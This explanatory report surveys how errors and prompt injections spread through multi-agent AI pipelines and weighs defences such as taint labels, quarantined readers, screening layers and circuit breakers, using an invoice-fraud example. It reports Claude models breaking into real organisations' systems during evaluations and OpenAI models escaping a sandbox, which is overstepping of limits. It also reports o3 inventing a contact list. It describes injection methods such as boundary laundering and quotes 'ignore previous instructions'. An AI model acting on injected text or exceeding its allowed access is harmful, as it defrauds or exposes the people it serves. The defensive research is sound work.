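An agent with less context may also guess what is missing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes a short summary to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport.

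For the invoice pipeline, the most serious drawback is that later agents lose a chance to catch mistakes. They are more likely to repair an error if they can see the original document, but an attacker would hide instructions in that same document. One compromise is to give the Matcher independent records, such as the purchase order, instead of the email. Another is to add a checker that sees the invoice and the extracted fields, has no tools, and can return only "match" or "no match". A hidden instruction could still make the checker return the wrong answer, but couldn't make it do anything else.

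There is a little evidence on what agents lose when they can't share information. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a contest in which agents tried to win as many computer games as they could. Agents announced in a group chat which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored more than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared information, agents stuck with the first game they tried. In a few trials on other goals, though, a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole group.

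### How a false contact list spread between separate computers

The same project, the AI Village, shows how agents can look isolated and still share routes by which errors could spread. The four agents that spent days looking for o3's invented contact list were organising a public event, and were built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each had its own computer, but they shared a group chat and online files, and each kept long-term notes.

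According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, Claude Opus searched its own mailbox to rebuild the list and produced a list of the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk. Claude Sonnet, which had created the empty file, did much the same and added three venues it had emailed. These real addresses would have made it harder for a newcomer to recognise that the list was invented.

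Reid and colleagues write that the belief spread between agents through the shared file system, without any message. In the project's own account, however, o3 gave Sonnet a direct instruction. Memory was a third route. In AI Digest's timeline of the event, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a staff member tells the agents that one of them probably made the story up and all of them then recorded it in their memories. Removing the belief would therefore have required correcting every agent's notes as well as deleting the file.

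Such errors persist in memory because agents repeatedly summarise their notes to save space. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that after enough summaries only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it as given. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with who created it and on what evidence. An agent that opened the empty file would have seen that Sonnet had made it, with no source. The same label would be useful on memory entries if it survived summarising.

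Every agent lost more than eight hours of working time to the episode, according to Tekofsky. o3 was unusually prone to inventing things, and Tekofsky reports that the later GPT-5.2 had not shown the same tendency. Tekofsky also warns that events in the Village show what can happen but are not controlled measurements. The case therefore shows that a false claim can become established through shared files and memory, but not how often this happens with current models.

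### Separate agents with the same blind spots

Mixing models from three companies did not protect the AI Village, perhaps partly because the agents deferred to one another. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes independently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between those with the same underlying design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

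Suppose the company runs a second Extractor on a different model and holds any invoice for which the two give different amounts. Each misreads ten invoices a day. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same invoice only about once in ten days. But an invoice that is hard for one to read is likely to be hard for the other. If the second Extractor misreads half of the invoices that the first one misreads, and picks the same wrong figure 60% of the time, three wrong amounts a day get through instead of ten. The 60% might be too low, though, because an invoice that shows a total with and without tax has one obvious wrong answer.

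A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with one another, so they often outvoted those that were right.

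Redundancy did better in an experiment on software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write programs to the same specification, a missile-defence exercise from a 1986 study, and ran 48 of the programs on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent. Even so, groups of three programs that took a majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. The voting programs were of roughly similar quality because each had first passed 200 tests, whereas the vote on the legal questions also included weaker models. This may explain part of the difference in results.

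Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Clearer instructions about which total to extract may therefore prevent more of the invoice company's shared errors than a third model would.

Using different models does more to prevent agents from failing in the same way than using different prompts. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs from the same model failed in very similar ways and that changing the prompt made almost no difference. Giving one model two job titles, such as "extractor" and "auditor", is therefore unlikely to provide an independent check. The paper also found that failures overlapped much less for some pairs of different models than for others.

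It may be possible to identify those pairs in advance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much two models' writing had in common by compressing their responses together, since shared patterns make the compressed text shorter. They then gave the same 38 models ten unrelated sets of test questions. Their measure of shared failure, corrected for chance, was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. A company with records of past invoices can test for shared failure more directly by running two candidate models on those invoices and counting how often they make the same mistake.

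### Checking that a boundary exists

A boundary can be missing for months without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. A misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner had left the internet connection open, although the test prompts stated that the models had no internet access.

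Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the first three cases to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the open connection. The earliest of the four cases dates from January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, after an initial search of about 141,000 test runs had missed it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either.

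Each case involved a single agent, so the cases are evidence about boundaries, not about cascades between agents. In one case the damage still spread, because 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that a model had published. Anthropic also faulted the models for pursuing their tasks recklessly and discounting signs that the targets were real. But it believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

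Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners to block internet access by default, keep the keys to the model provider's service outside the sandbox, and verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This goes beyond checking settings, which would not have revealed the unknown software flaw that OpenAI's models used to escape a properly sealed sandbox in another incident.

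An agent's own account is poor evidence that a boundary is working, and directly trying to cross the boundary is a more reliable test. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed a malicious package because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

The invoice company could run such attempts every morning and after any change to permissions. Using each agent's real credentials and network connection, an ordinary program would try to contact the bank from the Reader's sandbox, change a dummy supplier's account number as the Matcher, and open the mailbox as the Payer. If any attempt succeeded, the pipeline would not start. To test the separation of text, staff could send an invoice containing a unique, harmless phrase and then check whether that phrase appears in anything the Payer received.

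## Checking what passes from one agent to the next

Agents in a pipeline have to pass work to one another, so isolation boundaries deliberately leave a route open between them. Engineers can add a check at the handoff. It can be anything from a few lines of ordinary software to a second language model, and more expensive checks don't always catch more.

As a test case, suppose a fraudster copies a real supplier's $2,000 invoice, including the genuine order number, and changes only the bank account number. The new number has the right format but belongs to the fraudster. The trusted lookup in the supplier database would defeat this forgery, so assume the invoice pipeline still uses its original design, in which the account number passes from agent to agent.

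### Fixed formats and range checks

The check that takes the least computation is to compare each message against a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a message may contain and the form of each one. The schema for the handoff from the Extractor to the Matcher might allow a supplier number from an existing list, an amount between $0 and $10,000, an invoice number of up to 20 characters and an account number of ten digits. Ordinary software rejects everything else without using any tokens.

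A schema catches missing fields, output that the next program can't parse, and a misplaced decimal point that puts an amount out of range. Length limits also stop one agent from flooding the next with text, while most of the more resource-intensive checks add to the system's load.

A schema also leaves little room for malicious instructions. A ten-digit number has $10^{10}$ possible values, or about 33 bits of information, which is too little for a sentence. A free-text field for notes would have space for such instructions. But a forged account number still passes the schema check, because 33 bits are enough to identify any bank account. A checksum would not help, because checksums catch typing errors and the fraudster's account is real.

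### Instructions that copy themselves

Some malicious instructions tell the agent to repeat them, so each agent that obeys passes them to the next. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) demonstrated this in simple multi-agent systems, where self-copying instructions worked better than ordinary ones in most of the scenarios. Tagging messages that came from another agent significantly reduced the attacks' success rate when combined with other defences. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examined instructions saved in files that an agent reloads on a schedule, so an attack can resume long after the original message.

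Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, gives some idea of how often agents encounter hostile text. Simula Research Laboratory's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counted 506 prompt injection attacks among 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the first three days. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covered nine days and about 483,000 posts and comments. Pattern-matching software flagged 15,915 attacks of all kinds, of which about 590 (3.7%) were prompt injection.

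These counts depend heavily on the search patterns. A separate scan by Zhang and colleagues found 5,105 matches for manipulation phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and one of their examples of prompt injection is a bug report that included working attack code. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, one of the researchers explains that the most prolific manipulators were agents with instructions to behave that way.

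The counts also measure attempts, whether or not they succeeded. In one test that did succeed, reported by The Decoder, researchers published posts on Moltbook with links to a site they controlled, and more than 1,000 agent endpoints visited it within a week. The visits were harmless, but they show that many agents act on text from strangers. Posts that told a story worked and crude injections did not, so a filter that searches for typical attack phrases would probably miss the more effective attacks.

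### Labels that record where data came from

Software can label each piece of data with its origin and keep the label attached as agents use the data, instead of searching for suspicious wording. This is called taint tracking. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two basic integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and anything that combines the two becomes untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid any payment that untrusted text has influenced.

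The invoice company could label emails untrusted and the supplier database trusted, and allow payments only to trusted account numbers. This would block payment to the forged number without the software having to detect the forgery. But it would also block payment to every genuine new account number that arrives by email. And it would allow payment to a wrong number that an employee had typed into the database, because the label records a value's source, not whether it is correct.

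The amount is harder to protect because it always comes from the invoice, so a rule that required a trusted amount would block every payment. The company would need another check that relabels the amount as trusted, for example when it matches the purchase order.

Language models make labels difficult to maintain. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that labels are lost once a value enters a model's conversation, because nobody can tell which parts of the input shaped which parts of the output. Costa and colleagues therefore treat everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted. As a result, one email can bar an agent from doing anything important. In their tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with injected instructions, an ordinary GPT-4o agent completed 99% of the banking tasks when there was no attack. Adding labels and policy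 checks reduced this to 38%.

A looser approach is to estimate from the meaning of the text whether one passage influenced another. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that NeuroTaint, a tool that does this, found 94% of the real flows in a purpose-built test set, and that 92% of its alarms were correct. Because these estimates can be wrong, they don't offer the firm guarantee of a fixed rule.

Labels also have to stay attached to data when it is stored. According to *MemLineage* (2026), Costa and colleagues' system erases its labels at the end of each run. An instruction that an agent saves in long-term memory could therefore reappear in a later run with no record that it came from an untrusted source. Labels from another company's agents are even weaker evidence, since Reid and colleagues note that some failures between organisations are beyond the controls of any one of them. If a supplier's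 agent labels its invoice as verified, the buyer should still label it untrusted.

### A reader without tools

Untrusted text does less harm if it can be read only by a model that can't act, while a separate model takes the actions. Two designs from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, work this way.

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, the planning model receives a variable name instead of untrusted text. It can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents. If the next step depends on the contents, the planning model sends a question to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. The software can restrict the reply to a fixed form, as with the invoice checker that can answer only "match" or "no match".

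CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced, fixes more of the plan in advance. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text for the program to use. These values can determine which branch of the program runs, but they can't add a step.

Neither reader would notice that the invoice was forged. Each would accurately extract the fraudster's account number, and the rest of the system would handle the number safely as data and then pay the fraudster. Only an additional policy restricting where account numbers can come from would stop the payment. CaMeL supports such policies, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what they can block.

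Both designs did well against attacks that tried to change an agent's actions. No AgentDojo attack succeeded against FIDES with policy checks on, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues excluded attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions, and a forged account number is much more like the attacks they excluded.

FIDES recovered only part of the lost function. With policy checks on, it completed 53% of the banking tasks and between 41% and 59% in the other three groups of tasks, where the ordinary agent completed 70% to 93%. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. An invoice poses the same difficulty, because it is an outsider's request for money. A stronger model, o1, made better use of the design, completing 68% of travel tasks compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

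Later designs try to give up less. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents ELBA, which lets the reading agent use tools but restricts them after it has read untrusted data. With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL. Both designs resisted all 105 attacks even with policies off, so that test can't show which is safer. *PACE* (2026) describes a design that ties permission to one exact action and requires new permission after a relevant edit. In the invoice pipeline, changing the amount after the Approver had accepted it would cancel the approval.

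### Protected agents in an unprotected chain

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the handoffs between them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection. An orchestrator had to get job applicants' details from a database agent and send a summary to a colleague through a notification agent. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

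The first two agents handled the planted text as data. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text became trusted merely by passing from one agent to another. They also prove that if agents can forward what their tools return, any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source can receive a request that exposes this weakness.

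One proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff one channel for plain-language instructions and another for named values, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. The software blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it passes the values along with labels showing where they came from.

The researchers made 949 attack attempts on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% amounts to about nine attacks, all of which used boundary laundering. The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks the same systems completed when not under attack.

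| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, excluding tasks it refused | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 13% | 7% |

The two strongest models lost much less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not always a small amount. On a second benchmark, made up of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL runs scored 68% with Fable 5 and 80% with GPT-5.5, down from 88% for both.

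Most of the failures happened because the agents had committed to a plan before seeing any data. In several cases, a sub-agent could not find records for the requested dates or machine and returned records for similar ones. The parent agent used the wrong records because its program had no step to detect the substitution. Committing to a plan in advance is a defence against malicious instructions, but it can make wrong content harder to catch.

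GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The test may have been easy, since Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model. Their guarantee covers only systems in which parent agents call child agents, not those in which agents share a memory or talk as equals. It therefore doesn't directly cover an invoice pipeline with a shared database, though the pipeline's engineers could still keep instructions and data in separate channels at every handoff.

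### Asking the sender

Many bad handoffs are just unclear, and the receiving agent could resolve them by asking a question. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 logs of agents working together and sorted the handoff errors into four types. Corrupted results made up 37%, missing details 29%, and confusion over what a name or value referred to 27%. In the remaining 7%, the task went to an agent without the right skills.

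They then trained a small model, AgentAsk, to read each handoff and decide whether to ask a question, and if so, whom and what to ask. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, it raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the framework. The paper's headline gain of 4.69 points comes from a version that used the much larger GPT-5 to ask the questions. On one set of mathematics problems, AgentAsk added 8% to the running time and about 5% to the cost, while the GPT-5 version added 29% and 34%.

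One round of questions from AgentAsk resolved 83% of the missing details and 75% of the corrupted results, but only 58% of the confused references and 50% of the skill mismatches. Lin and colleagues counted an error as resolved if AgentAsk did not need to ask again, which is a weaker test than confirming that the answer was right.

Asking the Extractor a question might have kept the payment from going to the courier firm, because that invoice listed two account numbers and the Extractor could have looked again. A question would not stop the forgery, because the forged invoice has only one account number and the Extractor would confirm that it had copied it correctly. AgentAsk's tests did not include attackers, and a hijacked agent could give a false answer.

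### Outside records and a second model

Ordinary software can easily catch the forged account number by comparing it with the one on file for that supplier, which the fraudster doesn't control, and holding the payment if they differ. This also stops accidental errors. The check fails if the number on file is wrong or if there isn't one, as with a new supplier.

Checking takes little computing power, and most of the effort goes into following up alarms. If ten invoices a day mention a new account and one forgery arrives in 20 working days, a clerk will investigate about 200 alarms to find one fraud. After seeing so many genuine changes, the clerk may stop phoning suppliers to confirm them.

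A second model can judge free text that simple rules can't handle, such as an explanation that contradicts the attached figures. This adds at least one model call per handoff, and the judge may share the first model's blind spots. The judge also reads the untrusted text, so a hidden instruction can influence its verdict. Even a perfect judge would approve a forged invoice if it saw only the invoice and the fields extracted from it, because the two match.

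A small model can judge claims more strictly than a larger one. *From Spark to Fire* tested how well models judge whether a claim follows from the available evidence. GPT-4o-mini accepted 20.5% of the claims that did not follow, while a small classifier built for comparing statements accepted 2.3%. The percentages suggest a test set of only about 50 claims, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### A layer that screens every message

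Xie and colleagues, who modelled how errors spread, also combined several of these checks in a program that intercepts every message between agents. GPT-4o-mini first splits the message into claims small enough to verify separately. The program keeps a "lineage graph" of earlier claims, with their sources, their status and the links between them. The small classifier compares each new claim with the confirmed ones and labels it:

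- **Green** if the confirmed claims imply it. The claim goes through.
- **Red** if they contradict it. The program blocks the claim.
- **Yellow** if they do neither.

How the program handles yellow claims depends on the mode. Speed mode forwards them tagged as uncertain. Balanced mode verifies only those from influential agents, such as one that summarises or makes decisions, and Strict mode verifies them all. To verify a claim, the program retrieves evidence from a knowledge base and GPT-4o-mini judges the claim against it. A claim that passes becomes confirmed and one that fails becomes red. The program forwards unresolved claims with a tag.

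If a message contains any red claims, the program returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. A cap on retries stops two agents from sending a message back and forth forever. After the last retry, the program deletes any remaining red claims and forwards the yellow ones with a high-risk tag. Rejected messages could also be used to trip a circuit breaker.

If the supplier's real account number is among the confirmed claims, the forged number is red. Rewriting can't fix it because the Extractor copied it accurately, so the program eventually deletes it and the payment has no destination. If the supplier is new, the forged number is yellow, and in Speed mode it reaches the Payer with a tag. The Payer could still send the money, so the company should set a fixed rule that the Payer never pays on a tagged claim.

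### What the screening layer achieved

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on three frameworks with three kinds of attack: a plain false claim, one worded as company policy, and one worded as an urgent security warning. They ran each combination 120 times and compared the layer with three other defences. Reflection has each agent review its own message before sending it. AGrail checks whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. The control-flow guard checks only whether one agent may hand over to another. The table shows averages over the nine combinations. Tokens and time are counted for runs that ended in a usable, uninfected result.

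| Defence | Final result uninfected | Uninfected and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Screening, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Screening, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Screening, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept most results clean mainly by stopping the work. The screening layer blocked single claims and let the rest of each message through, which is probably why it left so many more usable results. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the control-flow guard, which doesn't check claims.

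According to the paper's summary, the layer prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs across its modes. That figure is the average for Speed mode, which kept only 58% of LangGraph runs clean when the false claim looked like company policy. The average also includes the plain false claims, which seldom succeeded even without a defence, and leaving them out lowers it to 86%. With the fake security warning on LangGraph, all three modes kept 77% of runs clean, so extra verification made no difference there.

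Speed mode succeeded even though it verifies nothing, either because the planted claims often contradicted something the program had already confirmed or because the tags made later agents more careful. If the first was the main reason, the layer would do worse on claims it has no record of.

Blocking was essential. In a separate test of Strict mode, only 3% of runs were clean when the program could not block or return claims, about the same as the 2% with no defence, even though it still used almost 35,000 tokens. Removing labelling and verification instead left 14% of runs clean, and removing the splitting into claims left 40% clean. A checker that only logs suspect claims would therefore do little to contain a cascade.

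Undefended runs in that test used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. As a rough comparison, Speed mode triples the tokens and Strict mode multiplies them by eight. If invoices were similar to the test tasks, the company would process about 14 million extra tokens a day in Speed mode and 50 million in Strict mode. The delay matters less because, with an invoice arriving every 36 seconds and each taking 150 seconds, the pipeline would have about four in progress at a time.

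### What the layer has to trust

The layer relies on the claims it has already confirmed and the tools it uses for verification. If a false claim becomes confirmed, the program will label restatements of it green and true claims that contradict it red. Suppose the courier's account number had entered the lineage graph as the supplier's. When the supplier later sent an invoice with the right number, the program would block it and cite the courier's number as evidence. Confirmed claims therefore need an expiry date or some way for a person to revoke them and everything the program confirmed based on them.

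The verification tools are a weak point too. Xie and colleagues built their own knowledge base for the tests, and a company would need one that covers its own suppliers, orders and prices. The judge in this step was GPT-4o-mini, which accepted a fifth of the unsupported claims in the comparison of classifiers. If the pipeline's agents can write to the knowledge base, an attacker may be able to plant both a claim and the evidence that supports it.

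Xie and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Each run contained one planted message, in wording chosen beforehand, and they list attackers who react to intermediate results as outside their scope. Real fraudsters can at least try again. If every forged message had an 11% chance of getting through, independently of the others, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

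$$1-0.89^{10} \approx 69\%.$$

An attacker who learned from each failure would probably do better. The layer may even help the attacker, because it returns rejected claims with the evidence against them, and a hijacked sender could use that evidence to revise its message. The cap on retries limits this within one task but not across many invoices. Rewording is much less useful against an origin label, because the software assigns the label based on where the text came from, regardless of what it says.

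## Setting circuit breakers between agents

A check at a handoff tests one message at a time, whereas a circuit breaker trips based on a running count of errors. An agent that misreads an account number produces no error to count, so a breaker between agents needs another signal to trip on. Every candidate signal either misses faults or stops some good work.

### How a software circuit breaker works

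A circuit breaker is a small program between a caller and a service, and every call goes through it. The idea comes from household breakers, whose only purpose, according to Brooker (2022), is to switch off during an overload before something melts or burns. Nygard's *Release It!* popularised the software version, and Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) briefly describes it with working code.

As in an electrical circuit, a closed breaker lets calls through and an open one blocks them. While closed, the breaker counts failed calls. In Fowler's simplest version, any success resets the count to zero, and five failures in a row open the breaker. An open breaker returns an error immediately without contacting the service, so callers no longer wait for timeouts. After a set waiting time, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial request through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes; otherwise,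 the waiting time starts again.

Counting failures in a row misses a service that fails every other request, so Fowler also suggests a threshold based on the failure rate, such as 50%. The rate has to be measured over a counting window, which can be a period of time or a number of requests. It also requires a minimum number of requests, or one failure out of two would open the breaker.

Hystrix, a library that Netflix (2012) released as open source, made such breakers common in large web services. Its default settings were:

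| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Counting window | 10 seconds |
| Minimum requests in the window | 20 |
| Failure rate that opens the breaker | 50% |
| Waiting time | 5 seconds |
| Time after which a call counts as failed | 1 second |

After the five seconds, Hystrix lets one trial request through, according to Today Software Magazine. The library has been in maintenance mode since 2018 (Semicolony, *Circuit breaker*), but its successors have similar settings.

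With these defaults, the invoice pipeline's breaker would stay closed even if every call failed, as long as the calls arrived at an even pace. The five agents normally make 50 model calls a minute, or about eight in ten seconds. When the Matcher replans, the total reaches 107 a minute, or about 18 in ten seconds, which is still below the minimum of 20. The one-second limit is also too short for language models, which often take longer than that to answer even when they are working normally.

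A window that covers a set number of calls avoids the first problem. SmallRye's *Circuit Breaker*, the documentation for a more recent library, gives the example of a breaker that opens when five of the last ten calls have failed. At 50 calls a minute, that window spans 12 seconds.

### Failing tools and model services

Circuit breakers work for agents almost unchanged when the failing part is a tool or a model provider, because both return errors that ordinary software can count. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between a group of agents and their model provider. In an earlier run of 11 coding agents on one account, three had failed because of connection errors. The program's breaker opens when at least half of 20 requests fail, waits ten seconds and then sends one trial request.

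The tests, run mainly on a simulated provider, provide little evidence of what the breaker itself contributes. When the researchers removed the component that contains the breaker and also adjusts how many requests run at once, one of 11 agents failed, compared with none for the full system. That difference could easily be chance, because the full system lost 18% of its agents in another test of the same scenario. Removing automatic retries had a much larger effect, with seven agents failing.

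Breakers can also protect individual tools. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design, modeled on *Release It!*, that gives every tool its own breaker and sends work to an alternative tool while the breaker is open. After a successful trial, traffic returns gradually over several calls so that the newly recovered tool doesn't fail again under full load.

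The breaker should not count some errors as failures. If the Matcher looks up a supplier that isn't in the database, "not found" is a correct answer, so a batch of new suppliers shouldn't open the breaker.

The way a caller handles an open breaker does need to change when the caller is an agent. Fowler notes that a caller needs a plan for an open breaker, such as queueing the work, but an agent tends to replan instead. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three agent set-ups, including OpenAI's and LangChain's. In all three, the model decides whether to retry a failed tool, and the only fixed limit is a cap of 25 or 40 steps.

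So a breaker in front of the supplier database would not stop the Matcher from replanning and using up the company's model calls. While the breaker is open, ordinary software should suspend the Matcher and queue its invoices without calling the model.

### What to count when the output is wrong

Wrong content doesn't raise an error, so the engineer has to choose another signal to trip the circuit breaker. Five such signals are in use or under study.

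| Trip signal | Can catch | Misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections by a schema or rule | Malformed output, values that contradict a record | Plausible values that no rule covers | The rule is wrong or out of date |
| Scores from a judge model | Contradictions in free text | Errors the judge would make too | Unusual but correct wording |
| Repeated identical tool calls | An agent stuck in a loop | An agent that is wrong once and moves on | Waiting for a slow process |
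| Unusual message patterns | Influence spreading between agents | One wrong value in an ordinary message | A burst of legitimate teamwork |
| Spending speed | Runaway loops, bursts of payments | Wrong payments at the normal pace | The end-of-month rush |

Rule-based rejections come from ordinary software and give the same verdict every time, but a faulty rule can do more harm than the agents. *Maat* tests such rules at the handoffs of six simulated business workflows. In the author's review of all 94 halts the rules caused, 58 had stopped a real defect, one was a legitimate request for help, and 35 were false alarms on correct work. When those halts were counted as failed work, four of the six workflows did worse with the rules than without them.

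The circuit breaker helped cause 22 of the 35 false alarms. It had kept its state from earlier trials and switched later checks to their strictest level, where a badly written rule rejected valid data. In a separate test, the breaker never tripped on a healthy pipeline, always tripped on an agent made to fail persistently, and cut the cost of running that agent by about 37%. Those are the two easiest cases, though, and harder ones, such as an agent that is wrong one time in five, fall between them.

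Repeated calls are a better signal than errors for detecting agents that get stuck. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) analyses 147 incidents on a platform where agents write software. In one, an agent made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes before a person stopped it. Every call succeeded, so a breaker that counts errors could not have tripped. The platform's breaker now trips after four identical calls. It counts rereading a file as progress if the contents have changed, because an earlier version penalised agents for checking their own edits.

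A breaker that is meant to detect progress can also trip while an agent is making it. One of the platform's breakers compared the failures that an agent reported after each repair attempt. For one class of failure, it compared only the name of the check, which stayed the same no matter how many defects the agent had fixed. The breaker therefore tripped on every third attempt. In one run it stopped an agent that was a single missing entry away from passing, and the run fell from six working components to three. Although these are one team's records of its own platform, engineers working on other systems should also confirm that a signal changes when the agent makes progress before relying on it.

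Agents don't always repeat themselves exactly, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests also comparing the meaning of consecutive actions and treating a similarity above 0.95 as a sign of a loop. In the invoice pipeline, this check would have to compare only actions on the same invoice, since two invoices from the same supplier are bound to look alike.

A signal that healthy agents almost never produce is especially useful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a spike in attempts to act outside an agent's permissions among its signals for agent breakers. The Payer has no reason to open the mailbox, so even one attempt justifies stopping it. This signal catches a hijacked agent that tries to exceed its permissions, but not one that uses its permitted access to pay the wrong supplier.

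For spending speed and other measurements without an obvious limit, the threshold has to be based on normal operation. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) reports a bug in which the software kept resetting its overload threshold to the 95th percentile of all readings so far. The threshold rose with the overload, so the alarm never went off. The fix was to calculate the threshold from the first 20 readings and then freeze it. A frozen threshold will become outdated as the business grows, so staff should recalculate it from a period they know was healthy.

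### Detecting a cascade while it runs

Message patterns are the most ambitious signal, because they might reveal a cascade even when each message looks harmless on its own. The detector in *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) looks for such patterns across four channels between agents: messages, shared memory, tool results, and running behaviour such as response times and errors. After each turn, it estimates for every pair of agents how much the first agent's activity helps predict the second's, beyond what the second's own history predicts. The estimates form a matrix of which agents influence which others.

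The matrix is then summarised by its two largest singular values, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which measure the strengths of the two strongest patterns of influence, in order. In a healthy team, $\lambda_1$ is much larger than $\lambda_2$. The researchers argue that in a cascade, separate routes of influence start to reinforce one another, so $\lambda_2$ catches up. The detector gives a first warning when $\lambda_1$ and the ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ rise together.

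It confirms the warning at once if the change is abrupt or involves several channels, provided that a strong enough path runs between agents. Otherwise it waits for a number of turns equal to

$$\left\lceil \frac{1}{1-\lambda_2/\lambda_1} \right\rceil$$

and confirms if the warning was on for at least half of them and at least one abrupt or multi-channel change occurred. With a ratio of 0.75, it waits four turns. None of this needs extra calls to a language model, and it added less than 1% to the running time.

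Venkatesh and colleagues ran 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones in each of four agent frameworks, 2,908 runs in total. The table compares CASPIAN with several alternatives in one of those frameworks, AutoGen. The middle column shows the share of attacks each method detects when its threshold is set to flag 5% of harmless runs.

| Method | Attacks detected | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|
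| Judge model reading one turn | 41% | 22% |
| Judge model reading ten turns | 61% | 44% |
| Judge model reading the finished run | 71% | n/a |
| BlindGuard, which looks for odd agents in the message graph | 65% | 52% |
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |

Averaged over all the frameworks, CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks, and 74% within five turns. It confirmed cascades an average of 1.5 to 2.7 turns after they began, depending on the framework and the set of attacks. The results for LLM Debate, a framework in which agents argue with one another, are inconsistent. The comparison with other methods gives CASPIAN a detection rate of 84%, but no figure in the breakdown by type of attack is above 76%.

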